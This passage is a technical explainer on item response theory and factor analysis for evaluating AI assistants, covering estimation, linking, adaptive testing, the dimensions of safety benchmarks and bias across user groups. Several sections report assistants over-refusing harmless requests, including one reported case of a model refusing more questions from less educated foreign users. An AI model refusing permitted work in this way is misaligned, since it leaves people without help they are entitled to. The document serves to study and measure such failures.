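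For scores between 0 and 1, Takayama and Shimizu treat P as the expected score instead of the probability of a pass. They fit the curve by maximising the sum of y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) over all entries, where y is the score. This is the usual formula for passes and fails, except that y can take values in between. The method requires P to be the correct average score at each latent score, but it doesn't require any particular spread around that average, so the standard errors need a separate calculation.

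Fractional scores and right-or-wrong scores may still measure different things. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question averages 0.6 when scored by probability, but gets every question right when it has to choose one option. Takayama and Shimizu compared two sets of results for the same 22 models. The Open LLM Leaderboard results were probabilities, while those from HELM, Stanford's framework for running many benchmarks on many models, were right or wrong answers. The models tended to get higher latent scores from the HELM results. Much of the gap in average performance disappeared when Takayama and Shimizu treated the most probable option on the leaderboard as the model's answer.

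### Fixing the scale and estimating the items

The two- and three-parameter formulas leave the zero point and unit of the latent scale undetermined. Adding 1 to every latent score and every difficulty leaves θ − b, and therefore every probability, unchanged. Doubling all the latent scores and difficulties while halving the discriminations also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Evaluators usually fix the scale by setting the average latent score to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. In the one-parameter model the unit is already the logit, so only the zero point has to be chosen.

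The evaluator should fit the model once, to all respondents together. Fitting it separately to Amharic speakers and English speakers, with an average of 0 in each group, would erase the difference between the groups' average scores.

Next come the difficulties and discriminations. Estimating them at the same time as every individual latent score seems natural, but each new respondent then adds another unknown. As Briggs explains in *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*, the estimates can then stay wrong however many respondents there are, and the discriminations tend to come out too high. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the problem by averaging over the possible latent scores of each respondent, so that only the items remain to be estimated. Bock and Aitkin, in *Marginal Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Item Parameters*, made this practical in 1981 with an algorithm that works roughly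 as follows:

1. Choose a grid of possible latent scores, such as ten points from −4 to 4. Weight each point by how common such scores are in a normal distribution, and guess starting values for the items.
2. For each respondent, calculate how probable their results would be at each grid point. Multiply by the weights and rescale the ten numbers so that they add up to 1. They are now the probabilities that the respondent belongs at each point.
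3. Add these probabilities over all respondents. This gives the expected number of respondents at each point, and the expected number of them who passed each item.
4. Fit each item's curve to those numbers, then return to step 2 with the new curves. Stop when the estimates no longer change.

Briggs applies the algorithm to a classic dataset of 1,000 people who each answered five items from a law school admission test. Every item starts with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0. With these starting values, a person who passed the first, third and fifth items has a 32% probability of being at −0.44, 49% at 0.44 and 14% at 1.33, with small probabilities at the other points. Adding up these probabilities for all 1,000 people puts about 402 of them at 0.44. Of these, 374 passed the first item and 206 passed the third, so step 4 gives the first item a lower difficulty.

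The normal distribution in step 1 is an awkward assumption when the aim is to find badly served users, because they may form a small cluster of very low scores, which a normal distribution does not have. Some programs can also estimate the weights from the data, although this requires more respondents.

### Many items and few respondents

Human tests often have thousands of test takers and a few dozen items. AI benchmarks usually have many items and few test takers, which makes the item estimates less reliable. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of test takers, so halving the error took four times as many test takers. Adding items made the latent scores more precise.

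For an item with average difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the estimated difficulty is roughly 2.2 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, assuming the latent scores are already known and have a standard deviation of 1. This is about 0.6 with 12 respondents, 0.16 with 192 and 0.07 with 1,000. Very easy and very hard items have larger errors.

Discrimination is harder to estimate. If the seven strongest of 12 models pass an item and the other five fail it, the curve fits better the steeper it gets, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Evaluators prevent this by adding a prior, a distribution of values they consider plausible before seeing the results. *The use of prior distributions in marginalized Bayesian item parameter estimation* credits Mislevy with extending marginal maximum likelihood in this way in 1986. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues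 use a log-normal prior for discrimination, which keeps it positive, and a normal prior for the item's intercept, which is the log-odds of success at θ = 0. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also uses priors and acknowledges that they don't fully make up for having few respondents.

With very few respondents, the estimates mostly reflect the prior, but a single number for each item does not show this. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) argues that evaluators who choose items by such numbers cannot tell how much to trust them, and it also estimates the uncertainty.

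*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of these methods, a simulation with 18,000 conditions. The simulation used item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language model benchmarks to generate artificial response matrices under three common item response models, then checked whether four estimation methods could recover the true values. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo (which draws many plausible sets of parameters instead of finding one best set), variational inference (which approximates the same result faster) and a neural network.

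The classical methods were sometimes computationally infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle them, but their item parameters and rankings could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities were not normally distributed. Both problems are likely in a search for weak cases, since a distribution with a long lower tail is not normal.

The simulation uses the kind of neural network that Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, where it appeared to work well. Trained on 12 models and 41,871 items, it predicted 80% of hidden results correctly, compared with 71% to 72% for four conventional methods. It also ranked the models identically on two halves of the test data. Three of the conventional methods came close, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between the halves, which for 12 models means that only one pair changed places.

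Zhou and colleagues also re-estimated the item parameters on random subsets of the items and got similar values, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.95. But the same 12 models answered every subset. If those models are unusual, the estimates from every subset will contain the same error, so this check can't reveal the problem Jiang and colleagues found. To test whether item parameters are stable, an evaluator should leave out respondents rather than items.

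A response matrix with a row for each user can have far more rows than a leaderboard, but it may contain less information than its size suggests, because rows that share a model tend to share its mistakes. Takayama and Shimizu note the same problem in their own analysis, where the standard errors treat results from related models as independent.

### Scoring a respondent

Once the item parameters are fixed, the evaluator can score each row. If we assume local independence, meaning that results on different items are unrelated once θ is known, the probability of a row is the product of the probabilities of its entries. The maximum likelihood estimate is the θ that makes this product largest.

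On a test of 40 items, each with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0.5, a respondent who passes 27 gets a maximum likelihood score of 0.99, and one who passes two gets −1.46. A respondent who passes none has no finite score, because the results become more probable the lower θ goes. In Briggs's data from a Colorado mathematics test, this happened to only one of 1,500 students, and two others had perfect scores. It will be much more common among users who each supply ten items.

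Alternatively, the evaluator can combine the row with a prior for θ, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This produces a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible θ given the respondent's results. The evaluator can report its mean or its highest point. Both are always finite, but they pull scores towards the average, more strongly when the results are less informative. In the 40-item test, the posterior mean for 27 successes is 0.95, almost the same as the maximum likelihood score. For two successes it is −1.30, compared with −1.46 under maximum likelihood, and for none it is −1.95.

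Estimated scores can therefore be too high for the worst-served respondents. In this test, a respondent whose true latent score is −2.5 has a 64% chance of passing no items and receiving an estimated score of −1.95.

In the Colorado data, the true standard deviation was 1 by construction. The standard deviation was 1.16 for maximum likelihood scores, excluding infinite ones, and 0.92 for posterior means. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99, so they ranked the students almost identically, but neither had the right spread for estimating a low quantile.

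### Why a hard test measures the weakest cases worst

Some items reveal more about a respondent than others. In the two-parameter model, the information from one item is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

and the test information is the sum over all items. The standard error of the latent score is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the test information. P × (1 − P) is largest when P is 50%, so an item is most informative about respondents who have an even chance of passing it. If a respondent is almost certain to pass or fail, the result reveals little.

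In the 40-item test, a respondent at θ = 1 has a success probability of 0.68 on each item. The information per item is 1.5² × 0.68 × 0.32, or about 0.49. The test information for 40 items is therefore 19.6, and the standard error is 0.23. At θ = −1.5, the success probability is 0.05, the test information is 4.1 and the standard error is 0.50. The table also shows what the results would be if the items had four answer options (c = 0.25).

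| Latent score | Success probability, no guessing | Expected successes in 40 items, no guessing | Standard error, no guessing | Standard error, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 27 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| −0.5 | 0.18 | 7 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| −1.5 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.41 |
| −2.5 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 1.01 | 5.66 |

The formula is a rough guide in the last row, where most respondents pass items only by luck, but the pattern is clear. A hard benchmark measures the weakest cases worst, and guessing makes this much worse because most of the successes in those cases are lucky guesses.

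Adding easier items would improve the estimate for the respondent at −1.5 far more efficiently than adding hard ones. Measuring this respondent as precisely as 40 hard items measure the respondent at 1 would take about 193 hard items. Seven items with a difficulty of −1.5 and the same discrimination would measure the respondent at −1.5 about as well as the 40 hard items do.

Benchmark designers often want hard items because they aim to separate the best models. One of the quality measures that Zhou and colleagues use, for example, gives higher scores to items on which the strongest model still has room to improve. Items that nearly every strong model passes score poorly on this measure, but they may distinguish a badly served user from a very badly served one. An evaluator interested in the lower tail should therefore check the test information at low latent scores before collecting data,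 and add easy items if it is too small.

### Linking different tests

Suppose one group of users takes test A and another takes test B. If the evaluator fits a separate model to each test, each scale has its own zero and unit, so a score of 1 on test A may not mean the same as a score of 1 on test B. Items that appear in both tests, called anchor items, can connect the scales.

For example, the anchors might have an average difficulty of −0.5 on scale A, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and an average of 0.3 on scale B, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Because the items are the same, these differences must come from the scales, and one unit on scale B equals 0.8 units on scale A. To convert a score from B to A, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.8 and subtracts 0.74, which moves the anchors' average from 0.3 to −0.5. A score of 1 on B becomes 0.06 on A. The evaluator can also combine both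 tests in a single response matrix, leave blanks where respondents did not take an item, and fit one model to the whole matrix. Because both groups answered the anchors, this puts their scores on the same scale without a separate conversion.

An error in the link shifts every score in one group by the same amount, so recruiting more users reduces it only if their results also improve the estimates of the anchors' difficulties. If the two tests have the same unit and each anchor's difficulty has a standard error of 0.3 on each test, the shift calculated from ten anchors has a standard error of about 0.13. The method also depends on the anchors being equally difficult for both groups at the same latent score. If they are harder for one group, the link will hide part of a real difference between the groups or create a false one.

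Shared respondents can link data sources, as shared items can. Takayama and Shimizu combined 6,465 entries that appear only on the Open LLM Leaderboard with 57 that appear only in HELM, using the same questions and the 22 models found in both. They needed this overlap to see that the 22 models shifted upward under HELM, which suggests that part of any gap between the other models comes from how the two sources record answers.

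### Complete, incomplete and adaptive tests

Truong and colleagues added testing with the one-parameter model to HELM. In a post announcing the tool, they compare its latent scores with ordinary averages on Civil Comments, a dataset for detecting toxic comments. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99 and ranked the models identically.

When all users answer the same items, the one-parameter model always ranks them in the same order as their average scores, because the latent score depends only on the number of successes and rises with it. The lowest tenth of users is therefore the same on either score, and an evaluator could find the worst-served users with a simple average. The two-parameter model can change the order, but only through its item discriminations, which may be poorly estimated.

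The latent score becomes useful when respondents answer different items, as in Kang's simulations. Truong and colleagues drew 50 easy and 50 hard 100-question subsets from each dataset and used them to score a model they had not used to estimate the difficulties. The model's latent scores on the subsets agreed with its latent score on the full dataset, but its average scores often differed from its full-dataset average.

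Another of their comparisons shows that knowing the difficulties of questions helps to predict which ones a model will pass, but it does not show that the latent score is a more stable measure of the model. They scored models on 50 questions and predicted their results on 50 others. They measured success by the chance that a question the model passed had received a higher prediction than one it failed, so random guessing would achieve 0.5. The latent score achieved 0.78 and the average achieved 0.5. The average could not have done better, because it predicts the same result for every question.

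The HELM tool's main purpose is adaptive testing, which chooses each respondent's items during the test. After every answer, it re-estimates θ and picks the remaining item with the most information at that value. In Truong and colleagues' simulations with 200 artificial respondents, this method needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection to reach the same reliability. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with several latent scores per model. After 16 items, this version could predict a model's accuracy on 112 unseen tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

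Adaptive testing suits the lower tail because it gives weak respondents easier items. In the earlier example, a respondent at −1.5 would soon stop receiving items of difficulty 0.5. This works only if the item bank contains enough easy items and the evaluator controls which items each user's assistant answers.

Prompts that users write themselves do not meet the second condition because most occur only once, so there are no other respondents from whom to estimate their difficulty. Truong and colleagues offer a possible solution by predicting an item's difficulty from its text. They fitted a linear model to Llama 3's numerical representations of the questions, and its predicted difficulties explained the results about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way.

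If confused or ungrammatical user prompts tend to get bad answers, the difficulty predictor may learn to rate them as difficult. Bad answers to users who write that way would then lower the assistant's latent score less than they should. To avoid this, the evaluator could predict difficulty from a cleaned-up version of each request, or give every group a common set of items in addition to its own.

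## Whether ability or safety is a single quantity

The formulas above give each respondent one latent score. They assume that a single number is enough to explain the statistical dependence between a respondent's results on different items. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of what language models know about local cultures, states this assumption formally.

Suppose half the items are harmful requests that an assistant should refuse, and half are harmless requests that it should answer. An assistant that refuses everything passes half the items, and so does one that answers everything. The one-parameter model gives both the same latent score, although they fail in opposite ways. A single score for each user would likewise treat someone who can't get help with a harmless question the same as someone who gets dangerous advice.

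### How to test for more than one latent score

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations between respondents' scores on several tests. Its purpose, according to *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), is to separate the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each. When there is only one factor, a test's loading is its correlation with that factor, and the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For example, if the loadings are 0.9 and 0.8, the correlation should be 0.72, and an actual correlation of 0.1 would mean that one factor is not enough to explain the scores.

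Each added factor explains more of the variance, so evaluators need a rule for when to stop. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. Another approach is to measure how badly the predicted correlations miss the actual ones. A common measure is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* defines as follows:

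RMSEA = √(max(χ² − df, 0) / ((N − 1) × df))

Here χ² measures the mismatch, N is the number of respondents, and df is the degrees of freedom, which is also the expected value of χ² if the factor model is correct. An RMSEA of 0 means no more mismatch than chance would produce, and values below 0.06 conventionally count as a close fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a baseline in which all the tests are unrelated. Its maximum is 1, and values above 0.95 conventionally count as acceptable.

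RMSEA and CFI can disagree because RMSEA tends to exaggerate misfit when there are few degrees of freedom. Partly for this reason, *Beyond Overlap*, which validates a short psychological questionnaire, accepts a one-factor model with an RMSEA of 0.10 but a CFI of 0.98.

Multidimensional item response models work directly from the items and give each respondent several latent scores. With two scores, the usual formula is

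P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

where a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two abilities, and a higher d makes the item easier. This model is compensatory, meaning that a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on the other. To choose the number of abilities, evaluators can hide some results, fit versions with one, two, three or more latent scores to the rest, and see which version predicts the hidden results best.

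### What eight safety benchmarks measure

The largest application of these methods to AI safety is the August 2026 study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute. They gave 192 models 5,255 items from eight benchmarks, covering harmful requests, over-refusal, harm that depends on context, and truthfulness. They then removed items that had no answers or did not distinguish between any models, leaving 5,067.

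With so few AI models for so many items, the discrimination estimates were unstable. To measure this, the researchers split the AI models into two random halves, fitted the two-parameter IRT model to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, these items retained only 28% of their discrimination in the other half. Adding priors raised this to 68%. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, priors raised it from 38% to 76%.

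Fonseca Rivera and colleagues next estimated a separate latent score on each benchmark for each of the 134 AI models with a valid result on every remaining item, then applied factor analysis to those scores. As a check, they also fitted multidimensional models directly to the items and tested them on AI models left out of the fitting. The last column shows how much each added latent score improved the log-likelihood of the left-out AI models' results, which is the log of the probability that the fitted model assigned to those results.

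| Latent scores | Variance explained by factor analysis | Fit of factor analysis | Gain in held-out log-likelihood, item-level check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 | – |
| 2 | 69% | CFI 0.88 | 14,718 |
| 3 | 77% | CFI 0.97 | 6,794 |
| 4 | – | – | 2,286 |

A one-factor model fits the eight benchmarks very badly. It estimates eight loadings from 28 correlations, which leaves 20 degrees of freedom. With 134 AI models, its RMSEA of 0.32 therefore corresponds to a χ² of about 290, whereas a correct factor model would give about 20.

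Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named their three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlates with contextual harm at 0.65.

The evidence for the third factor is weaker. CFI and one version of parallel analysis support three factors, but another version supports two. In the item-level check, a criterion that penalises extra parameters also supports two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use three factors but say they cannot cleanly decide between two and three. They consider it well established only that there are at least two.

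The factor names are also provisional, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge in a post about the study. The truthfulness factor is based on TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, but Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests. The contextual harm factor is based on AdvBench and the health benchmark Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by string matching. This factor may therefore partly reflect the scoring method.

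The clearest result is that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and models' latent scores on the two correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and latent scores on it correlate with those on the other two at between −0.67 and −0.77.

Averaging these three benchmarks cancels much of what they measure, because two reward refusing and OR-Bench-Hard penalizes it. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 25 adaptively chosen items to predict how the models rank on the average, the rank correlation was 0.79. It rose to 0.96 after they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores so that all three benchmarks rewarded refusing. The reversed average measures strictness precisely, but it doesn't measure how well a model serves users, since a model that refuses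 every request gets the highest score.

### Mixed abilities within one benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' main analysis assumes that each benchmark measures one ability. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for HarmBench in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using the results of 81 AI models on 398 items. HarmBench contains direct harmful requests, harmful requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and compared how well different item response models predicted the hidden ones.

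The best model with one latent score predicted the hidden results about as well as if it had always given the actual outcome a 72% probability. A model with a separate score for each of the three kinds of request reached 77%. Seven scores, one for each type of harm, did almost exactly as well as three. Scores on direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, whereas copyright scores correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it has memorised.

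Without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions in all five repetitions, but only from about 75% to 76%. A single score for the remaining items loses little when the aim is to compare models, but it could hide poor results for a group whose members mostly make one kind of request.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, looks for mixed abilities across a wider set of tests. Ai2 fitted a multidimensional model to the results of 100 language models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks test reasoning and ten test safety, but the method did not use these labels. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

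BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators usually count as a safety benchmark, aligned much more with reasoning than with safety. One of its questions describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. To answer without relying on a stereotype about age, a model has to keep track of who did what. A low BBQ score can therefore mean that the model misunderstood the question. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts aligned more with safety, while its harmless ones aligned more with reasoning.

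WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also aligned more with reasoning, but models with stronger reasoning tended to score lower. The benchmark counts a refusal or a failure to give the knowledge as success, so a weak model can look safe because it does not know the answers.

If an assistant scored low with non-native speakers on a safety test that included BBQ, this might be because it misunderstood them. In that case, training it to behave more safely would not help.

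### General ability and planning

Capability benchmarks look more like measures of one quantity. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. A possible reason, given in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026), is that language models share the basic training objective of predicting text, which may dominate their performance on very different tests.

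The factor may instead mostly reflect how large or recent a model is. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in leaderboard data appears to be a proxy for model size. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor on a more recent leaderboard.

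Zhu also shows that a second factor can be too weak to pass a statistical test and still be useful. Parallel analysis of 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks kept only one factor. Zhu then predicted scores on four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, each from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

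Planning gives clearer evidence of separate abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 open-weight models on 1,040 planning problems of eight kinds, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They compared the compensatory model with one that multiplies two probabilities:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − b₁))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₂ − b₂)))

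In this non-compensatory model, success requires both abilities. A respondent who is 2 logits above an item's difficulty on one ability and 2 logits below on the other has a 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%, chance of success. In a compensatory model that adds the two differences, they would cancel and the chance would be 50%.

Measuring two abilities instead of one hardly improved predictions of held-out results when strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other (compensatory abilities), but clearly improved them when it could not (non-compensatory abilities). Huang and colleagues call one ability operational reasoning, which covers tasks such as working out what an action changes, and the other structural enumeration, which covers questions such as whether a situation can ever arise. Using larger models and step-by-step reasoning improved operational reasoning but had little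 effect on structural enumeration.

An intervention by Huang and colleagues supports the distinction between structural enumeration and operational reasoning. When they gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of the situations that could arise, its accuracy on one task rose from 57% to 70%. Its estimated structural enumeration also rose, but its operational reasoning did not change detectably. This is stronger evidence than correlations, although the study did not include the leading proprietary models.

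### Why the counts differ

Evaluators sometimes choose the number of abilities rather than inferring it from the data. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities, labelled the items accordingly, and estimated all 35 for 41 models. They used 58 abilities for chemistry and 12 for computer science.

| Study | Respondents | Tests | Latent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
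| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 models | 8 safety benchmarks | 2 or 3 |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 models | HarmBench | More than 1 |
| Ai2 | 100 models | 10 safety and 6 reasoning benchmarks | 2 |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations | 12 capability benchmarks | 1 by parallel analysis |
| Huang and colleagues | 11 models, prompted in several ways | 8 planning tasks | 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 models | 3 mathematics benchmarks | 35, chosen in advance |

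The choice of tests explains much of the variation. An ability appears as a shared factor only if several tests or items depend on it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no reasoning benchmarks, so their analysis had little chance of finding the reasoning dimension that Ai2 found. Adding reasoning benchmarks also makes the difference between reasoning and safety one of the largest in the data, which may hide smaller differences between kinds of safety. Factor analysis of whole-benchmark scores cannot find a division inside a benchmark, such as the one between copyright and other requests in HarmBench.

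The number of factors found also depends on the stopping rule. *From Benchmarks to Skills* recovered eight factors from 60 models on 44 benchmarks, which Zhu attributes partly to a rule that keeps factors more readily than parallel analysis does. With small samples, parallel analysis keeps fewer factors, because random data then produce stronger factors by chance and a real factor has to be larger to pass.

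The choice of respondents is the most important difference for finding badly served users. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if respondents differ in it. Models differ greatly in size and age, which helps to produce a dominant general factor. If every row is the same assistant serving a different user, size and age don't vary. The remaining differences may come from how well the assistant understands a dialect or how readily it refuses certain people. All the studies in the table compare models, so none shows how many scores a comparison of users needs. To find out, an evaluator would have to repeat the test on a response matrix with a row for each user.

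### Traits that can be too strong

In the usual item response models, a higher latent score always makes success more likely. This suits abilities, but a tendency such as caution can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and give each item an ideal band, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Their formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

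P = A × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l))) × 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − θ)))

The constant A makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the band. The slope a is steeper for narrow bands, so that the chance is close to 50% at each limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

For example, one item offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the 50% chance of $30 is best. On Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' scale of risk aversion, the ideal band for this item runs from −3 to 1. With a starting slope of 1, a respondent at −1 is certain to succeed, while one at −5 (too reckless) and one at 3 (too cautious) each have about a 4% chance.

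Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed 12 models to show different degrees of four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to answer without knowing. Most of the estimated propensities closely followed the instructions. They also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model gets right on six existing benchmarks. They scored the predictions on the same scale as Truong and colleagues, where random guessing achieves 0.5. Adding propensities to measures of capability has so far brought only a small practical gain, raising the score by 0.019 on benchmarks the predictor had not seen and by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 on those it had.

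Refusal strictness behaves like a propensity on a test that mixes harmful and harmless requests. Suppose the chance of correctly refusing a harmful request is 88% at a strictness of 0 and rises with strictness on a logistic curve, while the chance of answering a harmless one is also 88% at 0 and falls in the same way. The average success rate is then 88% at 0, 74% at 2 or −2, and 56% at 4 or −4, so users in the middle of the scale are served best. A quantile regression of strictness at the 0.10 quantile would describe only users for whom the assistant refuses too little. The evaluator would also have to model the 0.90 quantile to find users for whom it refuses too much.

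Priors that keep discriminations positive can make the problem worse. If a test combines many harmful requests with a few harmless ones, such a prior will tend to push the discriminations of the harmless items towards zero, because the assistant fails those items for the users it treats most strictly. The latent score then mostly measures strictness, and users whose harmless requests the assistant refuses appear among the best served. These could include the less educated foreign users for whom Claude 3 Opus refused more questions.

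### Two groups with the same composite

Suppose an assistant's safety score is the average of two percentages: how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones.

| Group | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 55 | 75 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The composite is 75 for both groups, but the assistant refuses 45% of harmless requests from group A and 25% from group B. It complies with 5% of harmful requests from group A and 25% from group B. Which group it serves worse depends on how much each kind of failure matters. If refusing harmful requests counts for 70% of the composite, group A scores 83 and group B still scores 75. If it counts for 30%, group A scores 67. Choosing equal weights is also a judgement that a percentage point on one measure matters as much as a point on the other.

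A composite score can also hide a lower tail within a group. If half the users score 95 on one measure and 55 on another, and the other half score the reverse, every user averages 75. The composite then has no lower tail, even though the 0.10 quantile on each measure is 55.

The effect is large even when the scores cancel only partly. Suppose users' scores on each measure are normally distributed with a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, and the two measures correlate at −0.7, as similar measures do across models. The composite then has a standard deviation of 10 × √((1 − 0.7) / 2), or about 3.9. The 0.10 quantile is 62 on each measure but 70 on the composite, so the worst-served tenth seem much better served than they are. The correlation across users could differ from −0.7, and the evaluator should estimate it before combining the measures.

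The safest approach is to run a separate quantile regression for each measure. This needs more data, because dividing 25 well-matched items equally between two scores gives each a standard error of about 0.57 logits, compared with about 0.4 for a single score using all 25. Zhang and colleagues found that estimates for abilities with fewer than ten items agreed poorly with models' actual accuracy on those items, so an evaluator can't keep dividing a short test into finer categories.

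If a decision requires a single number, the evaluator should choose the weights according to how much harm each of the two failures does, before seeing which group scores better under them, and publish them with the separate scores. A company choosing a homework assistant and one choosing a chemistry assistant could reasonably use different weights. Readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate group means from the separate scores, but they need each user's pair of scores to calculate a low quantile of a new composite.

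## Whether items measure the same thing for every group

An item response model normally gives each item one difficulty and one discrimination for all respondents. But an item can be harder for one group than for another at the same latent score, which psychometricians call differential item functioning (DIF). The extra failures can then only appear in the model as lower latent scores for the group that found the item harder.

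To find DIF, an evaluator has to compare users from the two groups who have the same latent score, because a lower pass rate alone is not enough to show it. If an assistant succeeds on an item for 80% of English speakers and 60% of Amharic speakers, but is equally weaker for the Amharic speakers on every other item, then the Amharic speakers have lower latent scores and the item has no DIF. Psychometricians call this difference in latent scores impact.

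The general condition, which *Position* takes from a 1993 definition by Meredith, is that results at any given latent score have the same distribution in every group. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of success for two groups can be written as follows:

Group A: a(θ − b)

Group B: (a + Δa)(θ − b − Δb)

The item has no DIF if Δa and Δb are both zero. If only Δb is nonzero, the DIF is uniform, and the item is harder or easier for group B by the same number of logits at every latent score. If Δa is nonzero, the DIF is non-uniform, meaning it varies with the latent score. For example, an item might have a difficulty of 0 in both groups but a discrimination of 1.5 in group A and 0.5 in group B. At a latent score of 2, the chance of success is 95% in group A and 73% in group B. At −2, it is 5% in group A and 27% in group B.

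An average over all users could hide this pattern, because the two gaps have opposite signs. In their review *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) describe how to average the gap in success rates over a chosen range of latent scores instead. An evaluator looking for badly served users should choose a low range.

### Testing each item against anchors

The latent scores come from items that may have DIF, so the evaluator compares the groups through anchor items, as when linking two tests. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard used anchors to find which benchmark questions were harder or easier in translation than in English. The test for DIF has four steps. The difficulties in steps 2 and 3 are invented for illustration.

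1. Choose the anchors. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard ranked the items by difficulty in each language and took the quarter whose ranks varied least. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test.
2. Put the two languages on one scale. The evaluator fits a one-parameter model to each language separately. If the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.4 in English and 0.1 in Swahili, subtracting 0.5 from every Swahili difficulty makes the two averages equal.
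3. Estimate the shift of each remaining item. An item with a difficulty of 0.2 in English and 1.9 in Swahili has a corrected Swahili difficulty of 1.4, so it is 1.2 logits harder. With about 100 respondents, each difficulty has a standard error of roughly 0.22, and the difference between them has one of 0.31. The shift is almost four times its standard error, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 tests.
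4. Control false discoveries. If none of the 187 items had really shifted, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about nine. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/187, the second with 0.05 × 2/187, and so on. It finds the last p-value that is below its limit, and flags that item and all those before it. On average, at most 5% of the flagged items should then be false discoveries.

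The 5% limit depends on correct standard errors. Step 3 calculates them as if the respondents were independent, but related models tend to share mistakes. The evaluator also chooses the anchors from the same results used for the tests. Wallin and Huang warn that in this case, error rates are usually wrong if they are calculated as if the anchors had been fixed in advance.

### How shifted items change a group's score

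Suppose a test has 20 equally informative items, and six of them are 1.14 logits harder for group B, the average size of the shifts that Dhar and colleagues found on MGSM. If the evaluator ignores the DIF, group B's estimated latent score falls by about 6 × 1.14 / 20, or 0.34 logits, even though the group's ability hasn't changed. This calculation treats the effect as linear, and the exact fall is 0.31 if every item starts with an even chance of success.

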